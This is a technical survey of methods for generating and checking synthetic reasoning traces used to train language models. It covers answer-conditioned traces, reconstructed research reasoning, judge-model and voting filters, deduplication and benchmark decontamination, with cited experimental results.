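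Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of showing a model the answer when it writes reasoning traces. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write traces for 935 mathematics problems using two kinds of prompt. One gave only the problem, while the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept only the traces that reached the right answer and trained a copy of the model on each set.

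| Test | Trained on unaided traces | Trained on traces written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The filter did not catch the problem, since every trace in both sets had passed it. Training on unaided traces cut to the length of the others still gave 95.0% on MATH-500, so length was not the cause.

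The model stated the answer within the first fifth of the trace 47.4% of the time when it was shown the answer, compared with 26.6% when it was not. Lee and colleagues took the 438 traces that stated the answer early and deleted the line where it first appeared. Training on the shortened traces recovered 83% of the accuracy lost by training on the original 438.

The wording of the request mattered more than whether the answer was visible. When Lee and colleagues told the model to derive the result first and state the answer only at the end, the MATH-500 score was 90.7%. Two neutrally worded instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%, close to the 95.1% from traces written without seeing the answer. A developer who must show the model the answer can therefore avoid most of the drop in score by not asking the model to justify it.

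This seems to conflict with STaR, in which hinted traces helped. When Lee and colleagues copied STaR's mixture, adding hinted traces only for problems the model had failed, the MATH-500 score fell by 4.0 points. The tasks may explain the difference, because STaR used CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice, and Lee and colleagues found no reliable loss on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. STaR's model, GPT-J, was also much weaker, so it had more to gain from seeing hard questions. Neither team worked with papers or counted invented facts, so the size of the risk for scientific traces is unknown.

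### Tying the steps to the evidence

In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept the hint but tried to stop the teacher from inventing reasoning that leads to it. They used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with irrelevant paragraphs mixed in. The student, again Qwen3-8B, made four attempts at each of 4,000 questions, and they selected the best one. If the selected attempt had the right answer, the teacher, the larger Qwen3-14B, improved its reasoning without being given the answer separately. If the answer was wrong, the teacher was given the right one and repaired the reasoning.

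The repair prompt describes the answer as "a checking hint, not evidence". Its instructions are to use only the supplied paragraphs, remove unsupported claims, and not invent facts to justify the answer. The model must also connect the relevant facts explicitly and never mention that it had the answer.

Li and colleagues then gave the question, the paragraphs and each candidate trace to an untrained copy of the student. A candidate passed if the copy answered correctly, and the passing candidate that made the right answer most probable became the training text. Of 1,625 failed attempts, 1,004 got an accepted repair. For the other 621, the student trained on the answer with no reasoning, which is a sensible fallback because a missing trace does less harm than a made-up one.

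The student did improve. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on MuSiQue and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar question set that the student did not train on.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| STaR, with hinted traces | 51.0% | 61.3% |
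| MBT-R, an earlier rewriting method | 57.9% | 63.3% |
| *Beyond the Answer*, failed attempts left unrepaired | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| *Beyond the Answer*, full method | 58.4% | 68.6% |

Training on answers alone produced most of the gain on MuSiQue, and the differences among the best methods there are too small to trust with 1,000 test questions. The benefit of better traces shows on the unfamiliar questions, where training on answers alone made the student worse and the full method added 17 points. STaR-style hinted traces also helped on both sets, though they covered 3,671 questions, compared with only 1,466 for the student's own correct traces.

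It is unclear how much of this is due to the ban on outside facts, because Li and colleagues did not test the prompt without it. Leaving the failed attempts unrepaired lowered the score on unfamiliar questions by 6 points, but this is a weak comparison, because the student was then learning from faulty reasoning with the right answer attached at the end. Li and colleagues also did not count how many steps in the repaired traces the paragraphs supported. As they acknowledge, the untrained copy cannot settle this, because it reads the paragraphs as well as the trace and may answer correctly despite a false step.

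The prompt is easy to adopt, and a developer working from papers should probably use something like it. But the teacher model can base its reasoning on the evidence alone only if the passages it receives contain the connection that the reasoning requires.

### Reconstructing how researchers thought

The methods described so far require a question with a known answer. Some developers want to train a student model for broader tasks, such as planning a study or writing a paper, so they need the reasoning behind whole papers. A paper might report that a team used a certain coating, but it seldom records which other coatings the team considered or why it rejected them.

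In *COGTRL*, Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the goal, the constraints and the steps of the method from each of 4,990 arXiv papers in physics, computer science, mathematics, artificial intelligence, electrical engineering and biology. GPT-4o then used these to write the missing reasoning as a "cognitive trace", a short explanation placed before each step of why that step should advance the goal. It wrote three versions, three judge models scored them, and the version with the highest average score went into the training set.

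Human annotators checked 60 of the extracted goals, constraints and methods against the papers and gave them 2.58 out of 3 on average. They couldn't check the traces in the same way, because there was no record of the real reasoning. The judge models scored scientific accuracy but also gave credit for considering alternatives and trade-offs, so a teacher model that made up a plausible rejected alternative could score higher than one that stuck to the paper.

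Kumbhar and colleagues used these traces only for the first stage of training. They fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on them, then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote their own traces and steps and another model, o3-mini, scored both. The table shows the quality scores that two AI agents gave to the methods proposed after fine-tuning alone. In the last column, the student model wrote all its reasoning before writing any of the method.

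| Student and test field | No traces | A trace before each step | All traces first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, AI | 42.4 | 45.8 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, materials science | 45.8 | 47.4 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, AI | 43.1 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, materials science | 46.2 | 47.7 | 43.4 |

Synthetic reasoning helped the student model a little when it came directly before the step it explained. When all the reasoning came first, the student did worse than with no reasoning traces in three of the four comparisons. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores of the step-by-step versions to between 51.1 and 55.6, which accounted for most of the final gain. The agents' scores matched human experts' preferences 77% of the time, which is decent, but differences of two or three points could still be errors.

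Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, used a far larger set of 1.8 million arXiv papers. They tried to reconstruct how someone might have written each paper, a more modest aim than reconstructing the research. They first removed references, figures and appendices. A model then summarised every section and used the title and summaries to write a request for the paper and an overall plan. For each section, the model read the finished text and summaries of the other sections, then wrote the deliberation that might have preceded the section. It also wrote a final review to go before the abstract, which comes at the end.

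The sections and the abstract are the researchers' own words, and the model wrote everything else. Its additions expanded 30 billion tokens of papers to between 57 and 60 billion, so the model wrote about half of the final text. The training loss covers the plan, the deliberation and the paper, but not the request, so the student model learns to produce the invented reasoning as well as the real text.

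Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30 billion tokens of this material and 20 billion of general web text. They trained another copy on the same amounts of plain papers and web text, then gave both the same fine-tuning in writing. The reconstructed material led to an average writing score of 53.5 to 54.3, depending on which model wrote the deliberation, compared with 52.1 for plain papers and 51.9 for fine-tuning alone. Half of the reconstructed material was deliberation, so these higher scores came from training on only about half as much real paper text. The highest score came from deliberation written by the smallest of the three models used to write it, which had 4 billion parameters.

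Two other judge models also preferred all three versions trained on reconstructed material, but no people rated the writing. On questions about full research papers, one of the three clearly beat the model without the extra pretraining, one about matched it and one did slightly worse. All three beat the version trained on plain papers.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' actual deliberation remains unknown. A student can still learn from an invented plan, such as "The method should come before the results", even if nobody ever thought it, but an invented claim about the world, such as "A shorter trial would have missed the effect", may be false. COGTRL's traces justify scientific choices, so they probably contain more such claims than deliberation about how to organise a section. Both kinds of text are also written with hindsight, because the model works from the finished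 paper and is unlikely to include the false starts that a researcher would remember.

Xu and colleagues also made about 200,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. For most of them, a model first wrote an answer from the paper's text, then a request that would call for that answer, and finally the reasoning that leads from one to the other, with the answer in view. They told the model not to refer to the answer and deleted reasoning that contained phrases such as "the provided answer". This removes explicit references to the answer, but the answer still influences the reasoning. In 34% of the examples, the student model also has to write from the request alone, without the paper. If the answer contains a result that the request doesn't mention, the example trains the student to make up results.

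### Using recorded attempts

Less has to be made up when the reasoning was recorded as it happened. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) turned 1,000 AI papers into tasks called Scientist World, in which an AI agent runs experiments to try to beat the paper's method. They saved the agents' ideas, failed runs and scores, which cover about 6,400 hours of work. These records show how AI agents reached a result, which may differ from how the original researchers did, but the experiments really took place.

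They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from these records, each pairing a task with an agent's reasoning and final idea, after removing all fabricated results. The fine-tuned model has to propose ideas before anyone has run an experiment, so if its training text includes claims such as "this change raised accuracy by two points", it may learn to report experiments that never happened. A developer can delete such a claim or rewrite it as a conceptual argument, such as "this change should help because it reduces noise". Rewriting keeps the idea and removes the claim that it was tested, although the reason given could still be wrong.

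Lu and colleagues then had GPT 5.6 Sol carry out the student's ideas on ten papers kept out of training. On their scale, 0 matches the paper's own method and 100 is the typical size of the difference that a group of leading models made. The median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after fine-tuning and 106 after further reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of the gain came from fine-tuning, though ten papers is a small test. They did not report results for a student trained on uncleaned examples, so it is unclear how much the cleaning contributed.

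### The invented trial as three traces

The trial from the earlier sections shows how each method can go wrong. Suppose the teacher is asked, "On this trial's evidence, should a 70-year-old expect the drug to lower the symptom score more than placebo would?" The right answer is no, because the drug had no effect in patients over 65. Suppose also that the teacher gets only the passage with the main result when it answers the question, and the whole paper when it reconstructs the researchers' thinking.

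| Method | Step in the trace | Compared with the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Solving unaided | "The drug lowered the score by 3.1 points more than placebo over 12 weeks." | Supported |
| | "The trial included nobody over 65." | Unsupported, and false |
| | "So it gives no reason to expect a benefit at 70. The answer is no." | Right answer, but it rests on the false step |
| Working towards the answer "no" | "At 70, the answer should be no." | Right, but only repeats the hint |
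| | "The drug acts on a receptor that people lose with age." | Unsupported: the paper has nothing on how the drug works |
| | "Without the receptor, the 3.1-point advantage disappears." | Unsupported: the number is real, the explanation is not |
| Reconstructing the research | "Symptoms should settle by week 12, so the trial will last 12 weeks." | Unsupported reason for a real choice |
| | "Two hospitals can recruit enough patients." | Unsupported: the paper does not explain the choice |
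| | "Older patients may respond differently, so they need a separate analysis." | Unsupported: the researchers may have noticed the difference only afterwards |
| | "In patients over 65 the drug had no effect." | Supported: copied from the paper |

The first two traces would pass a filter that checks the final answer. With the whole paper and the prompt from *Beyond the Answer*, the teacher could write a sound two-step trace: the patient is 70, and the drug had no effect in patients over 65. With only the main-result passage, no sound trace leads to "no", so the best training example is the answer without reasoning.

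The untrained copy of the student might not enforce that. The story about the receptor makes "no" look more probable, so the copy could well accept it. A person or a program has to compare that step with the paper to catch the invented receptor.

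## Checking the text before training

The table lists seven common checks on synthetic text, in roughly the order a developer might run them before training. The order varies, but removing duplicates early saves money because it leaves fewer items for the slower checks. Each check compares the text with something else, such as the source paper or another model's answer, and finds only the faults that show up in that comparison.

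| Check | Compares | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Each statement with the source passage | Invented or altered details | Errors in the paper, and limits stated outside the passage |
| Answer matching | The final answer with a reference answer | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps, and a wrong reference answer |
| Voting | Several answers with one another | Random slips, unclear questions | Mistakes that the voters share |
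| Judge model | The text with a list of criteria | Vague questions, contradictions, some false claims | Many subtle errors |
| Expert reading | A sample with the whole paper | Most kinds of fault | Everything outside the sample |
| Duplicate removal | Training items with one another | Repeated items | A false item that occurs once |
| Decontamination | Training items with test questions | Leaked test questions | Reworded test questions, and all false statements |

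### One set of questions from start to finish

*MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) describes TextbookReasoning, a dataset that went through several of these checks. Llama 3.3 70B extracted existing questions and answers from about 12,800 university textbooks. An existing exercise with a worked solution is less risky than a question that a teacher model invents. More than 60% of the passages in mathematics books contained a question, compared with about 10% or less in other subjects.

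| Stage | Pairs left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 945,683 | |
| Duplicate removal | 767,893 | 177,790 (18.8%) |
| Filtering | 728,767 | 39,126 (5.1%) |
| Decontamination | 651,840 | 76,927 (10.6%) |

Only the filtering stage looked for faulty pairs, and it accounts for just 13% of the removals. Most of the others were duplicates.

Before filtering, another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the pairs using the textbook passage, adding missing context to the questions and missing steps to the answers. Llama 3.3 70B then filtered out pairs with contradictory reasoning, missing information or invalid answers. The rewriting affected the scores far more than any of the removals. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.33 on a group of science and mathematics benchmarks after training on the finished set, but only 13.15 when Fan and colleagues left the rewriting out. The drop is so large that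 it probably reflects how terse and incomplete the raw answers were more than how many were false. The rewriting can also introduce new errors, because it means a model wrote much of this "extracted" text.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether choosing the best pairs would help, using TextbookReasoning and two public sets: NaturalReasoning, which a model wrote from web text, and Nemotron-Science, which is partly synthetic. One filter kept the questions that drew the longest answers from a model, and another selected by difficulty. They compared each filter with a random selection of the same size. The table gives the average benchmark score.

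| Set | All pairs | Longest answers | By difficulty | Random | Share of pairs selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalReasoning | 57.44 | 56.69 | 57.17 | 57.41 | 40% |
| Nemotron-Science | 56.15 | 56.39 | 57.40 | 56.04 | 39% |
| TextbookReasoning | 58.33 | 56.18 | 56.68 | 56.18 | 46% |

Random choice did at least as well as the length filter on two of the three sets, and beat the difficulty filter on one. Only the difficulty filter on Nemotron-Science beat random choice by more than a point. No selection from TextbookReasoning matched the full set, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that the set contains few poor pairs. But the selections were less than half the size of the full set, and cutting it at random lowered scores about as much as filtering it, so the loss may come from having less text.

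Neither filter checks whether an answer is true, and the difficulty filter could favour wrong ones. A small model answered each question 16 times, and a larger model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 against the reference answer. If the reference is wrong, correct attempts score badly and the question looks hard. Fan and colleagues discarded questions with an average score below 1 as possibly faulty, but a question with a wrong reference could still average 1 or more if the small model sometimes made the same mistake.

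The text was useful despite any remaining errors. Fan and colleagues combined TextbookReasoning with their selections from the other two sets and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. The resulting model averaged 61.01, compared with 58.80 for the developer's own fine-tuned version.

### Comparing each statement with the source

A support check splits the text into single facts and compares each one with the source. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) does this for conclusions that AI agents write about medical evidence. A judge model checks separately whether each fact is supported by the abstract and plain-language summary of a trusted review. The developers of Kimi K2, a large open model, ran a similar fidelity check on rewritten text.

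The health study also runs the comparison in the other direction, checking whether the agent's conclusion contains a given fact. A developer could use this reverse check to catch omissions. In the invented trial, it would start from the exception "In patients over 65 the drug had no effect" and show that the teacher's answer leaves it out. No summary can include every fact in a paper, so a developer would probably want to limit the reverse check to the sample, the duration and any exceptions.

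Over-broad statements are harder to judge because the source paper supports part of them. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tests models on misleading claims that cite a real study but overstate, generalise or misread it. It scores a model's reasoning separately from its verdict, since a model can reject a claim for a reason unrelated to its actual fault. A developer who tunes a filter on verdicts alone would not notice these errors in reasoning.

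Benchmark scores may not show whether grounding text in a source helps. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 answer 55,000 hard questions without the textbook passages, then compared training on those answers with training on the repaired ones. The average score was 58.28 with the answers written without passages and 58.33 with the repaired answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that the passages reduced invented facts, but a difference of 0.05 points is not evidence for or against this.

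### Matching answers and taking votes

Answer matching, described in the previous section for reasoning traces, takes little compute, but it keeps correct answers reached through wrong steps and requires a trusted reference answer. When a model wrote the reference answer, developers often have other models answer the same question and check whether the answers agree.

In *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) used voting on multiple-choice questions made from papers in *Nature Communications*. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote three questions with answers for each paper, using the text without its figures and tables. Simple rules removed questions that referred to a figure or depended on detailed results. The model then refined each remaining question by rephrasing it, removing obvious clues and adding options, for example going from four to ten. This made lucky guesses rarer. A small model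 trained on the refined questions averaged 31.78% on three science benchmarks, compared with 28.83% for one trained on the unrefined questions.

For the vote, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a Mistral model of similar ability each answered every question four times, with "unanswerable" added as an option. Liu and colleagues discarded a question if most of its answers were "unanswerable", and sorted the rest into groups by how well the votes matched the original answer. They then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, examine 500 questions from each group.

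| Votes | Share of questions | Gemini agreed with the answer | Gemini rated unanswerable | Gemini rated hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All match the answer | 21.5% | 96.0% | 3.4% | 40.8% |
| Most match | 18.6% | 80.2% | 10.6% | 59.0% |
| Most differ | 25.8% | not reported | 12.6% | 60.4% |
| No majority | 24.2% | not reported | 28.8% | 70.6% |
| Discarded as unanswerable | 9.9% | | | |

The vote separated clear questions from doubtful ones, but it also favoured easy questions. A developer who kept only the questions with a unanimous vote would lose nearly four-fifths of the set.

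It is less clear whether this strictness improves the student. The small model averaged 24.52% before training, 31.78% after training on the unanimous group and 30.99% after training on the first three groups together, including the one where most votes contradicted the answer. Those runs used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for matching the original answer. Liu and colleagues also report gains from supervised fine-tuning on the unanimous group, but they did not use that method to compare the groups.

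Voting filters out random errors because independent errors rarely lead to the same wrong answer. It fails when the votes share a source of error. Suppose a model has learned something false that makes it give the same wrong answer 90% of the time. If a developer samples it eight times, that answer will get at least five votes in more than 99% of cases, and all eight in 43%. Taking more samples only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In WildSci, half the votes came from the model that wrote the answers, which made its own systematic errors more likely to win the vote.

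Using different models to check the text helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

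Voters can also make the same error when they all lack the same passage. If none of them is given the invented trial's sentence about older patients, they may all answer that the drug should help a 70-year-old.

### Judge models

A judge model can grade text on anything a developer can describe in a prompt, but it often misses subtle scientific errors. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,001 answers from AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. A model inserted an error into each answer by reversing a claim or swapping a term, such as RNA for DNA, and people kept only the versions that were plausible and false. Nine models then judged whether one answer at a time was correct, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The best, Gemma 3 27B, scored 71%, and GPT-4o scored 67%.

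Finding the error was harder. GPT-4o located 66% of the reversed claims and 47% of the swapped terms. Across all the models, 61% of the wrong locations they gave were unrelated to the actual error. When GPT-4o was shown the true and false versions side by side, it was right only 60% of the time.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably much better. The models also had no source passage to check the answers against, which made the task harder. The results still matter for existing training sets, because developers often use cheap models as filters. Llama 3.3 70B, which filtered TextbookReasoning, judged 67% of single answers correctly in *ReFACT* and located only 13% of the swapped terms.

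Judge models may also give text high scores because it sounds right. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of how pupils make mistakes in school mathematics, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 write reasoning that leads from each problem to a given wrong answer. A judge model gave 67.3% of the 26,584 reasoning traces its top score for realism. In a separate test, a small model continued each trace with the final answer hidden, and it reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of them.

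Part of that gap comes from the test itself. The small model recovered the intended answer from only 70.2% of the reference traces in the original dataset. If good traces pass at that rate and bad ones never do, a pass rate of 42.9% would mean that about 61% of the traces were good, which is not far below the judge's 67.3%. So the experiment shows that the two checks measure different things, but it is weaker evidence that the judge was badly wrong. The judge did catch some clear failures, such as a trace that correctly found that a package held 10 spoons, then subtracted 6 without justification to reach the required answer of 4.

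When Ikram and colleagues told a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to continue flawed reasoning and preserve its mistakes, it still reached the correct answer 70.4% of the time. This result is more worrying for developers, because a model may silently correct the mistakes in a faulty trace. A check that accepts a trace if a model can read it and then answer correctly may therefore pass many faulty traces. The filter in *Beyond the Answer*, described in the previous section, is a check of this kind.

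Judges do better on narrow tasks with clear criteria. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used judge models for tasks such as deciding whether a formula matched a published one. Five experts relabelled a sample without knowing the judges' decisions, and agreed with the judges about as often as they agreed with one another. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person rechecked 521 of a judge's decisions about citation fields and agreed with 80.4%. Most disagreements involved two kinds of field on which the judge was consistently too strict. Once someone finds a consistent mistake like this, a developer can correct it by changing the prompt. Success on such tasks may not carry over to long scientific text, where automatic fact-checking tools sometimes agree only weakly with experts.

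Adding more judges has the same weakness as adding voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give a formula for how much independent evidence a panel provides:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. When they compared pairs of answers, their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

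Judges that make independent errors can still be inaccurate. By majority vote, the three strong judges were right on 93.3% of the pairs, and the ten weaker ones on 60.3%. A developer with a limited budget should probably use one or two strong judges before assembling a large panel of weak ones, and should not treat a unanimous vote as proof. The researchers also tried weighting votes to allow for shared errors, but this was no better than a plain majority on eight sets of factual claims.

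### How many errors a filter leaves

Suppose a developer has 100,000 question-answer pairs, of which 10% are wrong, and a filter that removes 70% of the wrong pairs and 5% of the right ones. The filter removes 7,000 wrong pairs and 4,500 right ones. Of the 88,500 pairs left, 3.4% are wrong.

The developer could then run a second filter with the same catch rates, which would help only if it caught errors that the first one missed.

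| | Wrong pairs | Right pairs | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |
| After the first filter | 3,000 | 85,500 | 88,500 | 3.4% |
| After a second filter with independent errors | 900 | 81,225 | 82,125 | 1.1% |
| After a second filter that misses the same wrong pairs | 3,000 | 81,225 | 84,225 | 3.6% |

In the last row, the second filter makes the set slightly worse, because it discards another 5% of the right pairs and none of the wrong ones. Results for two similar judge models would probably fall between the last two rows. It makes more sense to combine different kinds of checks, such as a support check against the whole paper and a vote on the answer.

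The 3.4% that remain are also likely to be more plausible and more alike than the original errors as a whole, because they are the ones the filter could not recognise. In Krestnikov's experiments, described in the earlier section on the imitation loss, small models learned consistent errors as readily as the truth.

### Reading a sample by hand

Developers can only tell how well a filter works by having people check some of its decisions. In *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a model wrote 48,604 questions from 12,151 textbooks, standards and papers. Automatic checks removed 3,100 of them. Reviewers then removed 2,222 (4.9%) of the questions that had passed.

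That set was for testing models, so reviewing every item was justified. A training set is usually too big for that, so experts read a random sample. Suppose they read 300 of the 88,500 filtered pairs and find 10 wrong. The estimated error rate is 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 6.0%, or roughly 1,600 to 5,300 wrong pairs in the whole set. If they find none, the true rate could still be about 1%, which is almost 900 wrong pairs.

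Small checks are therefore less precise than they look. Two experts approved 92.2% of 160 pairs from CS-54K, the set of questions about AI papers described earlier. By the same method, the share of faulty pairs in the whole set could be between about 5% and 13%.

Experts should also read some of the pairs that the filter removed, because the pairs it kept show how many errors remain but not how many good pairs were lost. The filter's catch rate is especially hard to measure. If 10% of pairs are wrong, a random sample of 300 taken before filtering would contain only about 30 errors. If the filter caught 21 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. Developers can get a better estimate by planting known errors, as ReFACT did, though planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

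Like any other checker, the experts need the whole paper, not just the teacher's passage. A random sample can easily miss a fault that affects only one subject or format, so it helps to sample each subject and format separately.

### Removing duplicates

A model that trains on many copies of the same item gives it too much weight, whether or not it is true. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure for removing copies. Software first removes exact copies. It then uses a quick approximate comparison to find pairs of texts that share much of their wording, and finally counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If few enough changes are needed, it removes the text with the lower rank for source and quality.

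This kind of software can wrongly flag synthetic text because items made from the same source share so much wording. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model, reports checking records in which a model searched Wikipedia to answer questions. The default method would have removed 2,177 records, nearly all of them wrongly, because the long Wikipedia passages were the same even when the questions and answers differed. When the developers compared only the questions, reasoning, answers and tool calls, the software flagged two records, one of them wrongly. A developer who stores the source passage with each pair could easily have the same problem.

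Questions can also look alike but ask for different things. Liu and colleagues found two WildSci questions about the same carbon-capture material with a similarity score of 0.902, where 1 means identical. One was about the amount of carbon dioxide that a litre could capture, and the other was about the ratio of captured carbon dioxide to nitrogen.

Two pairs with the same question but different answers should be checked before either is deleted. Both answers may be good, which is why the Jais developers don't remove duplicates by question alone. But if the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and software that automatically keeps one may keep the wrong one and delete the contradiction that would have revealed the mistake.

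### Removing test questions

Decontamination removes training items that match benchmark questions. It doesn't check whether the text is true, but without it a developer can't tell whether a student model scores well because it learned the science or because it saw the questions in training.

The simplest method is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The Beam developers remove a document if it contains at least 30% of the 13-token runs in any test item. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared runs of eight tokens. The highest share of documents flagged was 0.026%, in the reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning.

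A low rate like that may be misleading, because a reworded or translated question may not share any long run of words with the original. Liu and colleagues searched for 13-word runs shared between WildSci and three benchmarks and found none, which rules out copying but not paraphrase. For TextbookReasoning, Fan and colleagues used embeddings to find the five test questions most similar to each training question, then had Llama 3.3 70B decide whether any was a paraphrase. They applied the same method to three public sets whose developers had already checked for leaks using n-grams (short runs of words), and found 19,000 leaked items in SCP-116K (another set of science questions), 66,000 in NaturalReasoning and 164,000 in Nemotron-Science.

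This method probably also removes some questions that were not leaked. It removed about a quarter of TextbookReasoning's biology and medicine pairs, compared with 4% of its mathematics pairs. Removing the flagged items changed the average scores of models trained on the four sets by between −1.63 and +0.31 points. A drop could mean that the leaked questions had inflated the score, or that the model had lost useful training examples on the same topics.

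In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that were worded differently from a test question but taught a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and for 75.9% of the questions in a set of CodeForces contest problems. They then tried to remove these items with several published decontamination methods. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches.

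They also trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the models had not seen. When reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, about the rate they estimate for real training data, the score on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were only similar to the questions barely changed the score. The gains varied between benchmarks and mostly did not carry over to related ones. These results show that synthetic training data can raise a score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The experiments used programming and logic problems, so the effect on science questions could be smaller or larger.

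Some developers now combine the methods. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's developers compared prompts with test questions by shared runs of words (n-grams) and by embeddings, then had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the close matches. This should catch more than n-grams alone, but the result still depends on a judge model. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, the judge missed 30.4% of the hand-labelled CodeForces matches in one category.

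Developers who generate questions can also check the source text before the teacher model writes anything. The pipeline in *Legal-R1* (2026) drops any legal text that shares too many 20-token runs with the benchmarks, because a teacher might paraphrase a leaked passage and make the leak hard to detect. A developer working from papers could do the same, and could also exclude every paper that a benchmark's questions came from if the benchmark lists its sources.

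## What a model learns from a teacher's reasoning

A student model trained on a teacher's reasoning traces usually gets more answers right, but its reasoning does not necessarily become more accurate. In one detailed test on medical exam questions, the student's answers improved while the share of false steps in its reasoning rose from under a third to about half. Other researchers have found that students learn almost as well from traces with wrong answers as from traces with right ones. These findings are compatible because most studies score only the final answer, not the steps before it.

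### Better answers, worse steps

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning traces for the training questions in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They tested Qwen3-8B on 1,273 other questions before and after fine-tuning it on the traces.

| | Base model | Trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
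| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Step error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

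$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 80 are right, that group has a gap of 0.10. The student's average gap fell from about 10 percentage points to about 3, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and calibration would conclude the training had gone well.

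The step error rate is the share of judged steps that contain a factual error. The teacher's rate on the test questions was 17.3%, so training left the student's rate much further from the teacher's. The student's traces also became shorter, with fewer correct steps and more false ones. By the audit's counts, the average trace had 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 false ones in the base model, and 3.2 of each in the student.

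The same student was no more accurate than the base model on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions (59.4% compared with 59.6%). Training still raised its step error rate on those questions from 32.2% to 49.5%.

### How the audit worked

Jiang and colleagues took one trace per question and split it into steps at the numbered lines, or into paragraphs if it had no numbers. They gave a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the options, the right answer and a single step, which it marked as correct, false or uncertain. The judge did not have the rest of the trace, so a plausible overall argument could not lead it to accept a false step. About 9% of steps were marked uncertain, and these do not count towards the error rate.

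As the previous section described, a text's style can affect a judge model's assessment. The base model often used numbered lists, but after training, the student wrote smoother prose. The researchers instructed the judge to ignore tone and confidence, and they repeated the audit in several other ways on the first 500 questions.

| Version of the audit | Base model | Trained student |
|---|---|---|
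| Main audit, all 1,273 questions | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Styles swapped: base model's steps as prose, student's as a numbered outline | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| Traces split by sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% |
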